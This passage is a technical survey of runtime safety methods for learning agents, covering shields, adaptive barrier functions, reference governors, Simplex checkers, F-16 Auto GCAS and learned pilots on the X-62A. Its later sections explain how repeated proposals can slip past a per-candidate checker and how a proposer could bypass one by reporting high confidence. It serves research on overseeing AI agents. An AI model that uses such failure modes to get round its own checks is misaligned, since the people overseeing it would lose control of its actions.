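Computing a new shield quickly doesn't help if that shield has no safe action for the robot's current state. Corsi and colleagues call this the safe handover problem. Their robot moves through an unknown area and detects obstacles only within a small square around itself. As the square moves, obstacles come into view, and the constraint on the shield changes at every step.

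They handle this by treating everything outside the square as unsafe. The program puts an artificial fence round the visible area, and each shield has to keep the robot inside it for ever, as if the robot would never receive further information. If the warehouse robot is in a straight aisle and its sensors reach 2 metres, it must always be able to stop within that distance, so it may not exceed 2 metres per second.

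The fence alone isn't enough in two dimensions. Suppose a drone can't hover and stays safe by flying a loop that just fits inside its visible square. It moves right, the square moves with it, and an obstacle appears at the right-hand edge. No loop fits in the new square, so the new shield permits no action. But the loop in the old square is still clear, so the algorithm keeps the old shield until it finds a new one that covers the current state. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe and always has at least one permitted action.

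In their simulations, this caution sometimes left the robot stuck, even though its learned controller had the entire map and only the shield had a limited view.

The proof also requires every obstacle to stay where it is, including those the robot hasn't yet detected. Under that assumption, the constraint, to hit nothing, never changes, and the robot only learns more about it. A rule that changes is harder to handle. If a manager closes an aisle while the robot is halfway along it, the old shield doesn't enforce the new rule, and no new shield could, because the robot is already violating it. One way around this is to delay the new rule until the state is in that rule's safe set. Until then, the agent follows the old rule while it heads for that set. This works for a closed aisle but not for a pallet that lands in front of the robot.

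### Adding tasks to a shield

Since a safety shield can leave a robot stuck, it would help to have a shield that also enforces progress. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, build one from strategy templates. A template describes a whole family of successful strategies by attaching simple conditions to the actions in a finite model:

- The agent must never take an unsafe action.
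- It must eventually stop taking a "co-live" action.
- If it keeps returning to states where the actions of a "live group" are available, it must keep taking at least one of them.

The shield enforces these conditions by adjusting the probabilities with which a learned policy chooses its actions. Suppose that at a junction the policy continues collecting rewards with probability 0.9 and heads for the charging station, a live action, with probability 0.1. Each time the robot passes the junction without going to charge, the shield adds γ to the weight of the live action. With γ = 0.1, five such visits raise the weight to 0.6, and after rescaling to make the probabilities sum to 1, the robot goes to charge with probability 0.4. The shield also removes any action whose probability has fallen to a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, it removes the collecting action after 170 visits without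 charging, so the robot is then certain to go to charge. An operator can raise γ during the run when the battery is low.

Anand and colleagues tested the shield on 383 small grid worlds, in which a robot trained to collect rewards also had to keep returning to a particular region. They compared it with a baseline that only made the policy more random. For a similar average reward, the robot visited the region much more often with the shield than with the baseline.

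When a new objective arrives, the program computes a template for it and merges that template with the existing ones. The guarantee still holds provided the agent can meet all the objectives together from its current state. This is the same handover condition, extended to cover progress as well as safety.

Anand and colleagues also describe a case in which the condition holds automatically. If the safety part of the robot's objectives stays fixed, only liveness objectives arrive during the run, and the robot can reach every relevant place from every safe state, then a new objective never shrinks the set of states from which the robot can succeed. The reachability assumption is common in robotics because most robots can retrace their path. A designer would want something close to this arrangement for an agent with a fixed top-level constraint and changing subgoals, but the assumption fails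 where actions are irreversible. An agent that has deleted a file can't return to a state in which the file exists, so a later subgoal that needs the file may be impossible.

### Goals with a history

Many instructions specify an order, such as "visit A, then B". If a second instruction arrives halfway through, the agent has to decide which of its past actions count towards each. Suppose a robot has already visited A when it receives the instruction "visit A, then C". It only has to visit B to complete the first instruction, but it has to visit A again for the second, because its earlier visit came before that instruction.

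*Incremental LTLf Synthesis* makes this precise for goals written in a logic of finite sequences. The new strategy must satisfy the old goal, measured from the start of the run, and the new goal, measured from now. The algorithm translates each goal into an automaton, a finite machine whose state records progress towards the goal. It advances the old automaton through the run so far, combines it with the new one and solves a game against the environment, much as one does for a shield. In this game, the agent tries to reach a state in which both goals are complete. If it can force this from its present position, it adopts the winning strategy; otherwise, the goals conflict.

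The paper proves that an agent that switches strategies in this way still achieves its original goal, whatever the environment does within the model. A guarantee about a goal can therefore still hold after the plan changes, but only because the algorithm proves it again each time.

In the worst case, the time needed to add a goal grows doubly exponentially with the length of the goals, though only polynomially with the length of the history. Storing the old automata saves a lot of that time. In tests with an hour for each problem, a program that stored them added 892 of 1,230 goals, while a baseline that rebuilt them each time added 692. In one set of problems, a robot that might get a flat tyre had to tour several locations. The faster program added all 30 goals with up to four locations, but with ten it added only 12 before running out of memory on a laptop with 8 gigabytes. Planning at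 this level of detail is feasible for a small household or warehouse task, but far from feasible for a language model's open-ended to-do list.

The logic also weakens "always", because over a finite sequence "always avoid the wall" applies only until the sequence ends, which is when the agent has finished its goals. A constraint that must still hold after every task is finished needs the kind of invariant a safety filter maintains.

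### When goals conflict

*Synthesis Foundations for Online LTLf Goal Management*, by De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, uses priorities to resolve conflicts between goals, rather than searching for the largest set of goals that the agent can achieve together, which may mean trying exponentially many combinations. The goal-management system keeps an ordered list of goals and a strategy that is guaranteed to achieve all of them. Its three operations are adopting a goal at a given position in the list, dropping a goal, and taking the next step of the strategy.

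Before adopting a goal, the system tests whether the agent can achieve it together with every goal above it in the list. If not, the system refuses the goal and changes nothing. If so, it inserts the goal and goes down the rest of the list in order, keeping each goal that the agent can still achieve together with those already kept.

Suppose a delivery robot has four goals, in order of priority: end the day at the charger, deliver to a nearby bay, deliver to a distant bay, and collect a box on the way home. An urgent delivery arrives and is ranked second. The battery has enough charge for the urgent delivery and the nearby bay, but not the distant bay, so the system drops the distant delivery. There is still enough charge to collect the box, so the system keeps that goal even though it ranks below the distant delivery.

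This is predictable and needs only one test for each goal, but a single high-ranking goal can displace any number of lower ones. The system also rejects a goal if any behaviour of the environment that the model allows, even a very unlikely one, could defeat it. It assumes that the agent can fully observe the state of its surroundings. As with a shield, the guarantee no longer holds if the surroundings do something that the model rules out, and someone then has to repair the model's assumptions.

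Pursuing a goal can have effects that remain after the agent abandons it. For example, a robot that gives up on a delivery may still be carrying the parcel. De Giacomo and colleagues contrast their approach with live synthesis, a related method for goals that change rather than accumulate. In live synthesis, the agent pursues the new goal but must still meet the "pending obligations" of the old one, such as putting the parcel somewhere safe.

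De Giacomo and colleagues note that one can treat hard constraints as goals at the top of the list. Adopting a goal lower down can never remove them, because the system only drops goals that rank below the new one. But the specification treats the top places like any others, so a request to adopt a new goal in first place can push out a constraint that conflicts with it, and a request to drop the first goal deletes whatever is there. A separate component that chooses the agent's goals makes these requests, and the goal-management system carries them out as given. To make the constraints permanent, a designer has to stop that component from dropping them or ranking anything above them.

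## Does the proof hold when the system learns its own model while acting?

So far the target and the limit have changed, but the model behind the proof has stayed the same. Suppose the warehouse floor is wet, so the brakes deliver only 80% of the deceleration the robot commands. From x = 8 at v = 2, a state that is safe under the old model, the robot would need until x = 10.5 to stop, even with full braking, so it would hit the wall at x = 10 at about 0.9 metres per second.

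The robot could learn how well its brakes work by commanding a deceleration, measuring how much speed it loses and correcting its model. But the least restrictive filter lets it keep its speed until x = 8 and only then applies the brakes. Even a perfect measurement comes too late, because the robot has already left the true safe set. If it had braked gently at x = 3, the same measurement would have moved its last safe position back to x = 7.5 before the robot got there. A proof for a learning system therefore has to cover the period when the model is still wrong.

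### Control with a wrong estimate

Adaptive control deals with systems whose equations have a known form but unknown constants, called parameters. The controller estimates each parameter, acts as if the estimates were correct, and adjusts them as the system responds.

A simplified model of a pole balanced on a cart shows how the proof works. Let x be the pole's lean from upright, in degrees, and suppose that

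dx/dt = θx + u,

where u is the control action and θ is an unknown constant that describes how fast the pole tips. If the controller knew θ, it could choose u = −θx − x. This would cancel the unknown term and leave dx/dt = −x, so the lean would die away. Instead, the controller uses its estimate θ̂ and chooses u = −θ̂x − x. If e = θ − θ̂ is the error in the estimate, the lean changes at rate −x + ex, so a large error can make it grow.

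To find a rule for adjusting the estimate, the designer writes down a Lyapunov function that counts both the lean and the error:

V = x²/2 + e²/(2γ).

Here γ, the adaptation gain, sets how fast the estimate changes. The first term changes at rate −x² + ex², which the designer can't compute because e is unknown. But if the estimate changes at rate γx², the second term changes at rate −ex², and the unknown parts cancel. V then changes at rate −x², so it keeps falling until the pole is upright. The same kind of argument applies when the system has to follow a moving target, with x as the tracking error, the distance from the target.

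The proof doesn't require the estimate to become correct. Suppose θ = 3 and γ = 1, the pole starts with a lean of 1 degree, and the first estimate is 0. The pole ends upright, but the estimate ends at about 4.24. Once x is near zero, the term θx has hardly any effect, so the controller has almost nothing to learn from. Engineers say such a motion lacks persistent excitation, meaning it doesn't vary enough to reveal the parameters.

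### Why stability is not enough

In this example, the lean rises from 1 degree to 2.24 before it falls, because the early estimates are too low. If the pole must never lean more than 2 degrees, the controller violates the constraint, even though the stability proof is correct. The proof limits the lean and the error jointly, so the lean can grow as long as the error shrinks enough. V starts at 5, which guarantees only that the lean stays below 3.17 degrees. This bound depends on the starting error, which the designer doesn't know.

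Taylor and Ames (2019) try to close this gap in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*. A safety proof has to show that the state stays within the safe set at every moment, including the start, when the estimate may be at its worst. Unlike the stability proof, theirs therefore requires a known bound on the estimate's initial error.

### A margin that covers the error

Suppose a robot must stay within 1 metre of the centre of a lane while an unknown, steady drift θ carries it sideways. If x is its distance to the right of the centre and u is the sideways speed it commands, then dx/dt = θ + u. The margin is h = 1 − x², which changes at rate

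−2x(θ̂ + u) − 2xe.

The filter can compute the first part and control it through u. The second part depends on the unknown error, so an ordinary barrier filter that treats its estimate as exact may let the robot cross the edge.

Taylor and Ames subtract a term for the error from the margin:

H = h − e²/(2γ).

If the estimate changes at rate 2γx, the new term contributes +2xe to the rate of change of H, which cancels the unknown part. H then changes at rate −2x(θ̂ + u), which the filter can compute. If the filter keeps this rate nonnegative, H never falls. So if H starts nonnegative, h stays at or above e²/(2γ), which is never negative, and the robot stays in its lane.

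H starts at zero or more only if the starting margin covers the largest possible error term. If the starting error is at most c, this requires h ≥ c²/(2γ) at the start, or γ ≥ c²/(2h). With c = 0.5 metres per second, a robot that starts in the centre needs a gain of at least 0.125. One that starts 0.9 metres from the centre must adapt faster, with a gain of at least 0.66.

The rule raises the estimate of rightward drift whenever the robot is right of centre, whatever the real drift is. It is designed to protect the margin, so the estimate may not match the real drift. The robot's destination doesn't appear in the proof, so the robot can change its subgoals without invalidating the proof.

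The drawback is that H must never decrease, so the filter forbids any action that, according to the estimate, would take the robot further from the centre, even when it has plenty of room. Ordinary control barrier functions avoid this excessive caution by letting the margin shrink at a limited rate. That relaxation fails here because e is unknown, so the filter can't compute H, and using h instead overstates the margin. Taylor and Ames prove this with the lane equation. They choose a controller that satisfies the relaxed condition and show that the position and the error settle into a cycle that carries the robot over the edge.

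In a car-following simulation, making h constant except near the limit reduced the filter's caution, so it intervened only when the car got close to the limit. The filter kept an otherwise unsafe speed controller within the limit, even though the initial friction estimates were ten times too high.

### Approaching the edge

A robust adaptive barrier function replaces the unknown error term with its largest possible value. *Unmatched Control Barrier Functions* (Lopez and Slotine, 2022) summarises this earlier method before extending it. The method assumes that the designer knows a bounded range for each parameter. In the lane example, if the drift and its estimate both lie between −0.25 and 0.25 metres per second, the error is never more than 0.5. With γ = 1, the error term is at most 0.125, so the filter uses h − 0.125 as its margin. This margin never exceeds H, so the filter can safely let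 it shrink in the usual way. The robot can now move up to about 0.94 metres from the centre. A higher gain, or measurements that narrow the range, would let it get closer to the edge.

Another difficulty arises when the safe set itself depends on the unknown parameter. On the wet floor, the margin is 10 − x − v²/(2θ), where θ is the braking the robot can achieve. At x = 7.5 and v = 2, lowering the estimate of θ from 1 to 0.8 cuts the margin from 0.5 metres to zero, with no change in the robot's position or speed. The earlier adaptive methods account for this in the definition of the barrier function, but such functions are hard to find because each must satisfy a condition on a modified system that depends on the function itself.

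With Lopez and Slotine's unmatched barrier functions, the designer constructs a barrier function for each possible parameter value, as if that value were known, and the filter uses the one for its current estimate. To prove safety, Lopez and Slotine multiply the safety margin by a factor that rises just enough to compensate when a change in the estimate reduces the margin. The same factor multiplies the adaptation gain, so the system adapts faster when changes in the estimate reduce the margin. The factor must stay within fixed limits. Adding damping can ensure this, but the proof then guarantees only that the system stays within a somewhat larger set than the designer wanted.

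The method assumes that a safe action exists for every possible parameter value and that the starting margin covers the largest error term. The unknown parameters must also enter the equations linearly, and the designer must know exactly how each command affects the system. The wet floor violates this last assumption because the robot doesn't know how much its brake command will slow it. Lopez and Slotine mention that uncertainty about the controls' effect, combined with limits on the controls, can make the safe set depend on the unknown parameters, but their theorems don't cover this case.

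### Combining safety, progress and learning

In *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, Kamaldar (2026) combines three terms in a single energy function. One grows without limit as the system approaches the edge of the safe set, another measures the distance from the target, and the third measures the parameter error. Kamaldar proves that the energy can rise only by a finite amount in any finite time. Reaching the edge would take infinite energy, so the system never reaches it.

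The rule for adjusting the estimate follows from this function. It responds to the system's distance from the target and to the difference between predicted and measured motion, and it responds more strongly to danger as the margin shrinks. The safety proof does not require persistent excitation or a correct final estimate, and it holds for any bounded error in the measured rate of change.

Kamaldar compared this composite filter with a robust one, which guards against the worst possible parameters at every moment. In one simulation, a car had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind another without knowing its own rolling resistance or air drag. The robust filter kept the car at least 2.81 metres from the limit, and 6.27 metres on average. With the composite filter, the smallest margin was 0.17 metres and the average was 0.53. The estimates never reached the true values, but the car stayed safe.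 In another simulation, a drone had to fly through a 0.4-metre gap in an unknown crosswind. The composite filter got it through, while the robust filter failed entirely.

The target appears in this proof, unlike in the earlier versions. But the theorem applies from any state strictly inside the safe set, so the argument can restart when the agent picks a new target, as long as that target is also inside the set.

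The other assumptions are more restrictive. The parameters must be constant and bounded, and the controls must directly affect the rate at which the margin changes. Kamaldar also proves that the filter always has a permitted action, but the proof assumes unlimited force. The simulated car had a limit on its braking and acceleration, and reached it. The warehouse robot's problem at x = 8 is that it can't brake any harder.

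### Governors with a learned model

The reference governor for a fixed model was safe because it could always keep its old target. That no longer works if the model changes. In the tank example, the governor set the target to 9.17 because the model predicted that the pressure would peak exactly at the limit of 10. While the pressure is rising, new data raise the estimated overshoot from 20% to 30%, and the predicted peak becomes 10.42. Keeping the old target would now exceed the limit. The governor would have to lower the target, but it can search only between the old target and the desired one, which is higher.

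*Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (Oveissi and Goel, 2026) studies this problem with a controller that starts without a model and identifies one from measurements as it runs. At each step, the governor freezes the latest model, predicts 200 steps ahead and searches a range of targets, including ones below the old target. If no target satisfies the predicted constraints, it picks the one with the smallest predicted violation, with a slight preference for targets close to the desired one.

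Oveissi and Goel simulated a simple linear system, a nonlinear oscillator and a fluid-like system with 100 state variables, of which the controller measured seven. The governor kept all three within their limits. In the last two, the model at times predicted that every available target would break a constraint. The systems still stayed within their limits, but there is no proof that they would. Oveissi and Goel explicitly don't guarantee recursive feasibility, constraint satisfaction or stability. The induction fails at the step that requires a target that was safe at one time step to be safe at the next.

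Zhao, Kolmanovsky and Hovakimyan (2022), in *Integrated Adaptive Control and Reference Governors for Constrained Systems with State-Dependent Uncertainties*, keep the guarantee by letting the system learn without changing the governor's model. An adaptive controller estimates the unknown forces and cancels them as well as it can. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound on how far the real system can stray from an ideal one without unknown forces. The governor makes its predictions for the ideal system and tightens the constraints by that bound. For example, if the real pressure stays within 0.3 of the ideal pressure, the governor lowers the limit from 10 to 9.7. Because the governor's model never changes, keeping the old target remains safe.

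The designer must know how large the unknown forces can be and how quickly they can vary with time and with the state. The forces must also act through the same channels as the controls, so that the controls can cancel them. Faster estimation and cancellation can in theory make the bound as small as the designer likes, but they also let high-frequency signals into the controls, which makes the system less robust.

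### Staying where the model is reliable

Adaptive methods assume that the designer knows the form of the equations. Learning agents often use neural networks instead, which need less prior knowledge but can be badly wrong about situations unlike their training data. A predictive safety filter makes this worse, because its search for a safe plan may find one that looks safe only because the model is wrong.

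To prevent this, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, train several networks on the same data. Each predicts the next state and the size of the random noise. When their predictions differ, the likely reason is a lack of data. The filter treats the model as reliable only for combinations of states and actions where this difference is small relative to the predicted noise. These combinations form the "certain set".

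For each step of a plan, the filter calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach, given the noise and calculation errors. It accepts the plan only if these regions satisfy the constraint, stay in the certain set and end in a terminal set where a known controller can keep the system safe. A new subgoal can therefore be out of reach simply because the agent has no data about the route. The filter then holds the agent back until the agent has gathered enough data nearby.

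The theory assumes that the agent starts with a safe controller and that the certain set only grows. The second assumption ensures that an acceptable plan stays acceptable, as the fixed model did before. Retraining a neural network can violate this assumption, because new data can make its predictions worse elsewhere.

Frauenknecht and colleagues checked the predicted regions against 100,000 simulated runs of a cart with a pole, and the regions always contained the simulated states. For this test, they assumed they knew the noise bound and how sharply the dynamics could vary. For their learning experiments, they used a simpler calculation without these constants and allowed the filter to relax its constraints when it found no plan. They acknowledge that these changes break the formal guarantees. On a pendulum, the cart and a drone, agents using their filter violated the constraints less often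 than agents using an earlier neural-network filter, and earned similar rewards to agents with no filter.

The simpler calculation also replaces a strict bound on the noise with a range that contains the noise with a chosen probability, so the risk of a violation accumulates over a long run. If each step is safe with probability 0.999 and failures are independent, the chance of completing 10,000 steps without a violation is less than one in 20,000.

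### Starting cautious

Whether learning endangers a proof depends largely on whether it shrinks or expands the safe set. If a robot assumes good brakes and then discovers that the floor is wet, it has to shrink its safe set and may already be outside it. Starting with the worst plausible brakes avoids this problem because learning can then only expand the set. These updates work like relaxing a constraint, which is always safe.

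Suppose the warehouse robot knows only that its braking lies between 0.6 and 1. At v = 2, it must plan to stop by braking at 0.6, so its last safe position is x = 6.67. It brakes gently early on, and the measurements narrow the range to between 0.75 and 0.85, which moves the last safe position forward to x = 7.33. The true value of 0.8 would allow x = 7.5, so the remaining uncertainty sets the last safe position back by only 17 centimetres. Lopez and Slotine prove a version of their theorem for this kind of learning, in which the bound on the error never increases.

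This works only while the measurements remain valid. If someone spills more water and the braking falls to 0.6, a robot that starts braking at x = 7.33 needs 3.33 metres to stop and hits the wall. The adaptive barrier proofs rule this out by assuming constant parameters. Kamaldar suggests treating slow changes as a small disturbance, but leaves extending the proof to changing parameters for future work. A robot that works for months would have to widen its range again as its measurements age, and either test its brakes regularly or slow down.

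## Can a checker outside the agent carry the whole guarantee?

Adaptive methods build safety into a system's learning rule, so designers who change that rule have to prove safety again. This is impractical for an agent built around a neural network or a language model, because its developers keep retraining or replacing that part. With runtime assurance, designers verify a checker and a fallback outside the agent, which guard the system while it runs. Both are much simpler than the agent, and the proof assumes nothing about the component that makes proposals.

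Aviation has a strong interest in this approach. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) explains that the rules for commercial aircraft cover any failure expected more often than about once in a billion flight hours, and that neural networks are often too complex for rigorous proof. Hobbs and colleagues still see a checker as extra protection, not a substitute for some confidence in the proposer.

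### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind, Simplex, dates from the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes its three parts. An unverified advanced controller (the proposer) normally runs the machine. A verified baseline controller (the fallback) can keep the machine within a safe region, usually with worse performance. A verified decision module (the checker) checks the machine's state at regular intervals and hands control to the fallback if the machine could otherwise leave the safe region before the next check.

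Suppose the warehouse robot's decision module checks every tenth of a second, and the fallback is full braking. At x = 7.5 and v = 2, the worst the proposer can do before the next check is accelerate fully. The robot would then be at about x = 7.7, moving at 2.1 metres per second, and could still stop at x = 9.91, so the proposer keeps control. At x = 7.7 and v = 2, the same acceleration would move the stopping point to x = 10.11, beyond the wall. The module therefore switches to full braking, and the robot stops at x = 9.7. A module that also reads the proposed action can be less strict, because it only has to predict the effect of that action. It would let the robot hold its speed until the next check.

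The safety proof is the same recursive-feasibility argument used for predictive filters, with the fallback replacing the stored plan. The module lets the proposer act for one period only if the constraint will hold throughout that period and the fallback will still work at its end. So if the fallback works at the start, it will also work at every later check.

So besides being harmless in itself, an admitted action must leave the fallback usable, a requirement that Hobbs and colleagues call viability. If the robot's fallback is to pull into a side bay, driving past the last bay causes no collision, but it leaves the robot with no bay to pull into. Most aircraft can't stop in the air, so their fallback may have to end with flying in a safe circle, as it did for the drone that couldn't hover.

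Designers also have to decide when the checker returns control to the proposer. An "unlatched" checker returns it as soon as the state is safe enough. If the proposer keeps accelerating towards the wall, the robot alternates between full acceleration and full braking, which wears out the machine. A "latched" checker keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition holds, such as the robot having stopped or a person having inspected it.

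### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

A system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), has protected US Air Force F-16 fighters since late 2014. The pilot is the proposer, and the fallback is a single manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began this manoeuvre now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes within a buffer distance of the terrain, the computer starts the manoeuvre. It ends the manoeuvre as soon as the aircraft is clear of the ground.

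The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) doesn't use the pilot's aims in its calculation, so it works the same way whether the pilot is in a mock dogfight or unconscious. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

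Hobbs and colleagues list the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots can switch the system off, and one told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to do so. The designers therefore had to make it act as late as possible. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from this that a recovery counts as a nuisance only if it starts 1.5 seconds or more before the last possible moment.

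Lockheed Martin, which developed Auto GCAS with the Air Force and NASA, says on its page *Auto GCAS* that the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same numbers in December 2026, as a minimum. An undated official page, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, gives a total of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Counting saves takes judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving another fighter, the F-22. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin counted only one.

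These saves are good evidence that a simple fallback can rescue a real machine from a proposer that has failed completely, but they don't show how often the system fails to act when it should. The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that it can prevent 98% of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, an impressive figure but well short of an invariant. By design, the system won't start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it needs has failed. According to the laboratory, it also depends on satellite positioning and the terrain map. It doesn't prevent collisions between aircraft.

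### Learned pilots on the X-62A

In Auto GCAS, the proposer is a trained human who wants to survive. Machine-learning agents took the pilot's place in tests of a similar arrangement on the X-62A, a modified F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School. They first flew it in December 2022, according to *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), an announcement by DARPA, the Pentagon agency that ran the programme. By September 2023 the aircraft had made 21 test flights for the programme (DefenseScoop, 2024), during which the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The agents progressed to mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

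The Air Current reports that the aircraft's checker, a set of "safety trips" dating from the late 1990s, monitors over 200 limits and did not change when engineers installed the learned pilots. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said this let the team revise an agent using data from one flight and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness problems. This is the main practical promise of runtime assurance. But 21 flights are too few to measure a small risk. Even if every flight had stayed within its limits, the true failure rate could be as high as 13% per flight at the 95% confidence level.

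Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. They put their own checker on the X-62A and asked a human pilot to try to break the limits it enforced. These covered altitude, acceleration and the edges of a permitted area, sometimes in combination. The aircraft stayed within the limits in all 14 tests across five flights.

Their checker, Guardrails, predicts how a return to level flight would go from the current state and blends the pilot's command with that manoeuvre. The pilot has full control when the aircraft is far from a limit. As the predicted margin shrinks, the manoeuvre gets more weight, until it replaces the pilot's command entirely. This avoids the sudden takeover of a Simplex switch. However, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*,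 point out that blending is hard to verify because the two commands can cancel each other. If a robot's proposer steers left round a pillar and its fallback steers right, an even blend sends the robot straight towards the pillar.

### Several components and several fallbacks

Many agents have one component that picks destinations and another that steers. A checker around each component may not be enough, because the safety of one can depend on what the other does. Phan and colleagues study a small rover that must never run out of power. Its mission planner chooses the targets, and the planner's fallback is to send the rover back to the last power station it visited. That works only if the rover can get there on its remaining charge, and the unverified navigation controller might take a detour that uses too much power.

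The solution is to give each component a contract that states what it guarantees and what it assumes about the others. The navigation component guarantees that the way back will never take more energy than the rover has used since leaving the station. Suppose a full battery holds 100 units, and the rover uses at most 2 units between checks. If the rover has used 48 units at a check, the planner can let it continue, because by the next check it will have used at most 50 and have at least 50 left for the return. If it has used 49, it could reach the next check with only 49 units left and a return that needs 51, so the planner has to turn it back.

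Only the navigation component's own fallback can uphold this guarantee, so when the planner switches to its fallback, the navigation component must switch too. Phan and colleagues call this coordinated switching. They prove that the rover never runs out of power and never hits a stationary obstacle, though the proof would not cover moving obstacles. The proof holds whichever targets the planner's unverified controller picks, even if the planner keeps changing them.

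Jäger and colleagues address a different weakness of Simplex. A fallback can recover the system only from certain states, and if designers underestimate that set, the checker interrupts the proposer too early. Their version has several verified fallbacks, each of which may recover from states where the others can't. They do most of the analysis in advance, for small ranges of conditions such as path curvature. At run time, the decision module combines the results that apply to the current conditions. Switching between fallbacks needs its own proof, because alternating between two stable controllers can make a system unstable.

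The method was tested in simulation and on a wheeled robot that had to follow a path. It kept the robot safe when faults were injected and when a controller trained to imitate demonstrations was in charge. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands. A checker can therefore use more than one fallback without being slow.

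### When the proposer can try again

In these examples, the checker evaluates one proposal at a time. Modern planners often generate many candidates and use the first or best one that passes. An agent that picks a new subgoal whenever the checker rejects the old one does much the same. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that retries can defeat a checker that is reliable on each candidate separately. Their paper, a draft from September 2026, is purely theoretical.

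Suppose the warehouse robot stands at a junction of ten aisles, all of them blocked. The checker has a separate noisy reading for each aisle, and each blocked aisle has a 5% chance of passing the test. The proposer suggests one aisle after another until one passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that the checker rejects all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. The robot therefore drives into a blocked aisle with probability 0.40. With 50 aisles, the probability is 0.92. Repeated proposals are enough to cause this failure, even if nobody designed the proposer to fool the checker.

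The size of the effect depends on how often the errors coincide. If one dirty lens causes all of them, they occur together and retrying makes no difference. In the worst case, they never coincide, and each new candidate adds its full 5%.

| Candidates tried | Errors always coincide | Errors independent | Errors never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
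| 20 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 1 |

Statisticians know a similar problem from research, where a scientist who tests enough hypotheses will find one that looks significant by chance.

### Certifying a whole set at once

The remedy is for the checker to choose the whole set of actions it will admit at this step before it considers any proposal. The checker fails if even one action in this set would break the constraint or leave the fallback unusable. Wan and colleagues call the checker setwise sound at a given level if the probability of such a failure is at most that level.

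At the junction, the designers could make the test stricter, so that each blocked aisle passes with probability 0.5% instead of 5%. The chance that the set contains any of the ten blocked aisles is then at most 5%, however the errors are related. This limit holds no matter how many times the proposer tries, because the set doesn't change between attempts. But a stricter test also rejects more clear aisles.

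Wan and colleagues prove that setwise soundness is necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that holds for every proposer. Every admitted action comes from the set, so a bad action can get through only if the set contains one, and if it does, some possible proposer would pick it. For the worst possible proposer, the probability of executing a bad proposal therefore equals the probability that the set contains a bad action. A lower error rate for individual candidates can't replace setwise soundness, because it doesn't measure that probability.

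A more general way to build the set is for the checker to compute a region that very probably contains the true state, and admit only actions that are safe from every state in that region. Suppose the robot's speed is 2 and its position reading is x = 7, with an error of up to 0.2 metres. The barrier condition permits an acceleration of up to −0.5 at x = 7 but only up to −0.6 at x = 7.2, so the checker admits only −0.6 or below. This calculation is deterministic, so the only remaining risk in the checker is that the true state lies outside the region.

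Designers can easily overestimate how reliable such a region is. If 13 measurements each have a 95% interval and their errors are independent, the chance that all 13 intervals contain the true values is only 51%, so designers have to calibrate the region as a whole.

### The bound and what it assumes

For a run of T steps, the theorem limits the risk as follows:

probability of any violation ≤ ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_T + η.

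Each ᾱ is the setwise risk at one step. The last term, η, is the design risk. It covers cases where the system breaks the constraint even though the checker made no mistake, for example because the brakes are weaker than the designers assumed. In classic Simplex, the state is known exactly and the switching rule is deterministic, so only η remains.

With a risk of 0.00001 per step and a design risk of 0.01, the bound for 1,000 steps is 0.02. After 100,000 steps, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. An agent that works for months therefore needs a region that contains the true state throughout the run with high probability. If the region has a 0.01 chance of ever missing the true state, the bound for the whole run is again 0.02. Statistical methods for building such regions exist, but Wan and colleagues caution that extending them to a hidden state that changes over time requires further assumptions.

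Replacing the proposer mid-run doesn't affect the bound. Each ᾱ has to hold after every history and for every proposer, including one that can see the true state, the sensor noise and the set of admitted actions. A new proposer changes how likely each history is, but the bound already covers them all. It also covers a new subgoal, which is a smaller change than a new proposer. The proposer affects only how much the agent achieves, since a poor one triggers the fallback more often.

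This argument needs what Wan and colleagues call the no-bypass assumption. Under this assumption, the system executes a proposal only if it is in the certified set and otherwise uses the fallback, and the proposer has no other route to the motors. The proposer's output also must not be able to weaken the check. Narrowing the certified set to the actions the proposer suggested does no harm. But if the checker skips its test whenever the proposer reports high confidence, the proposer can bypass the checker by always reporting high confidence. Auto GCAS violates the assumption by design, because the pilot can override it. The override makes sense for a pilot who has good reasons to land or fly low, but giving it to an untrusted agent would void the guarantee.

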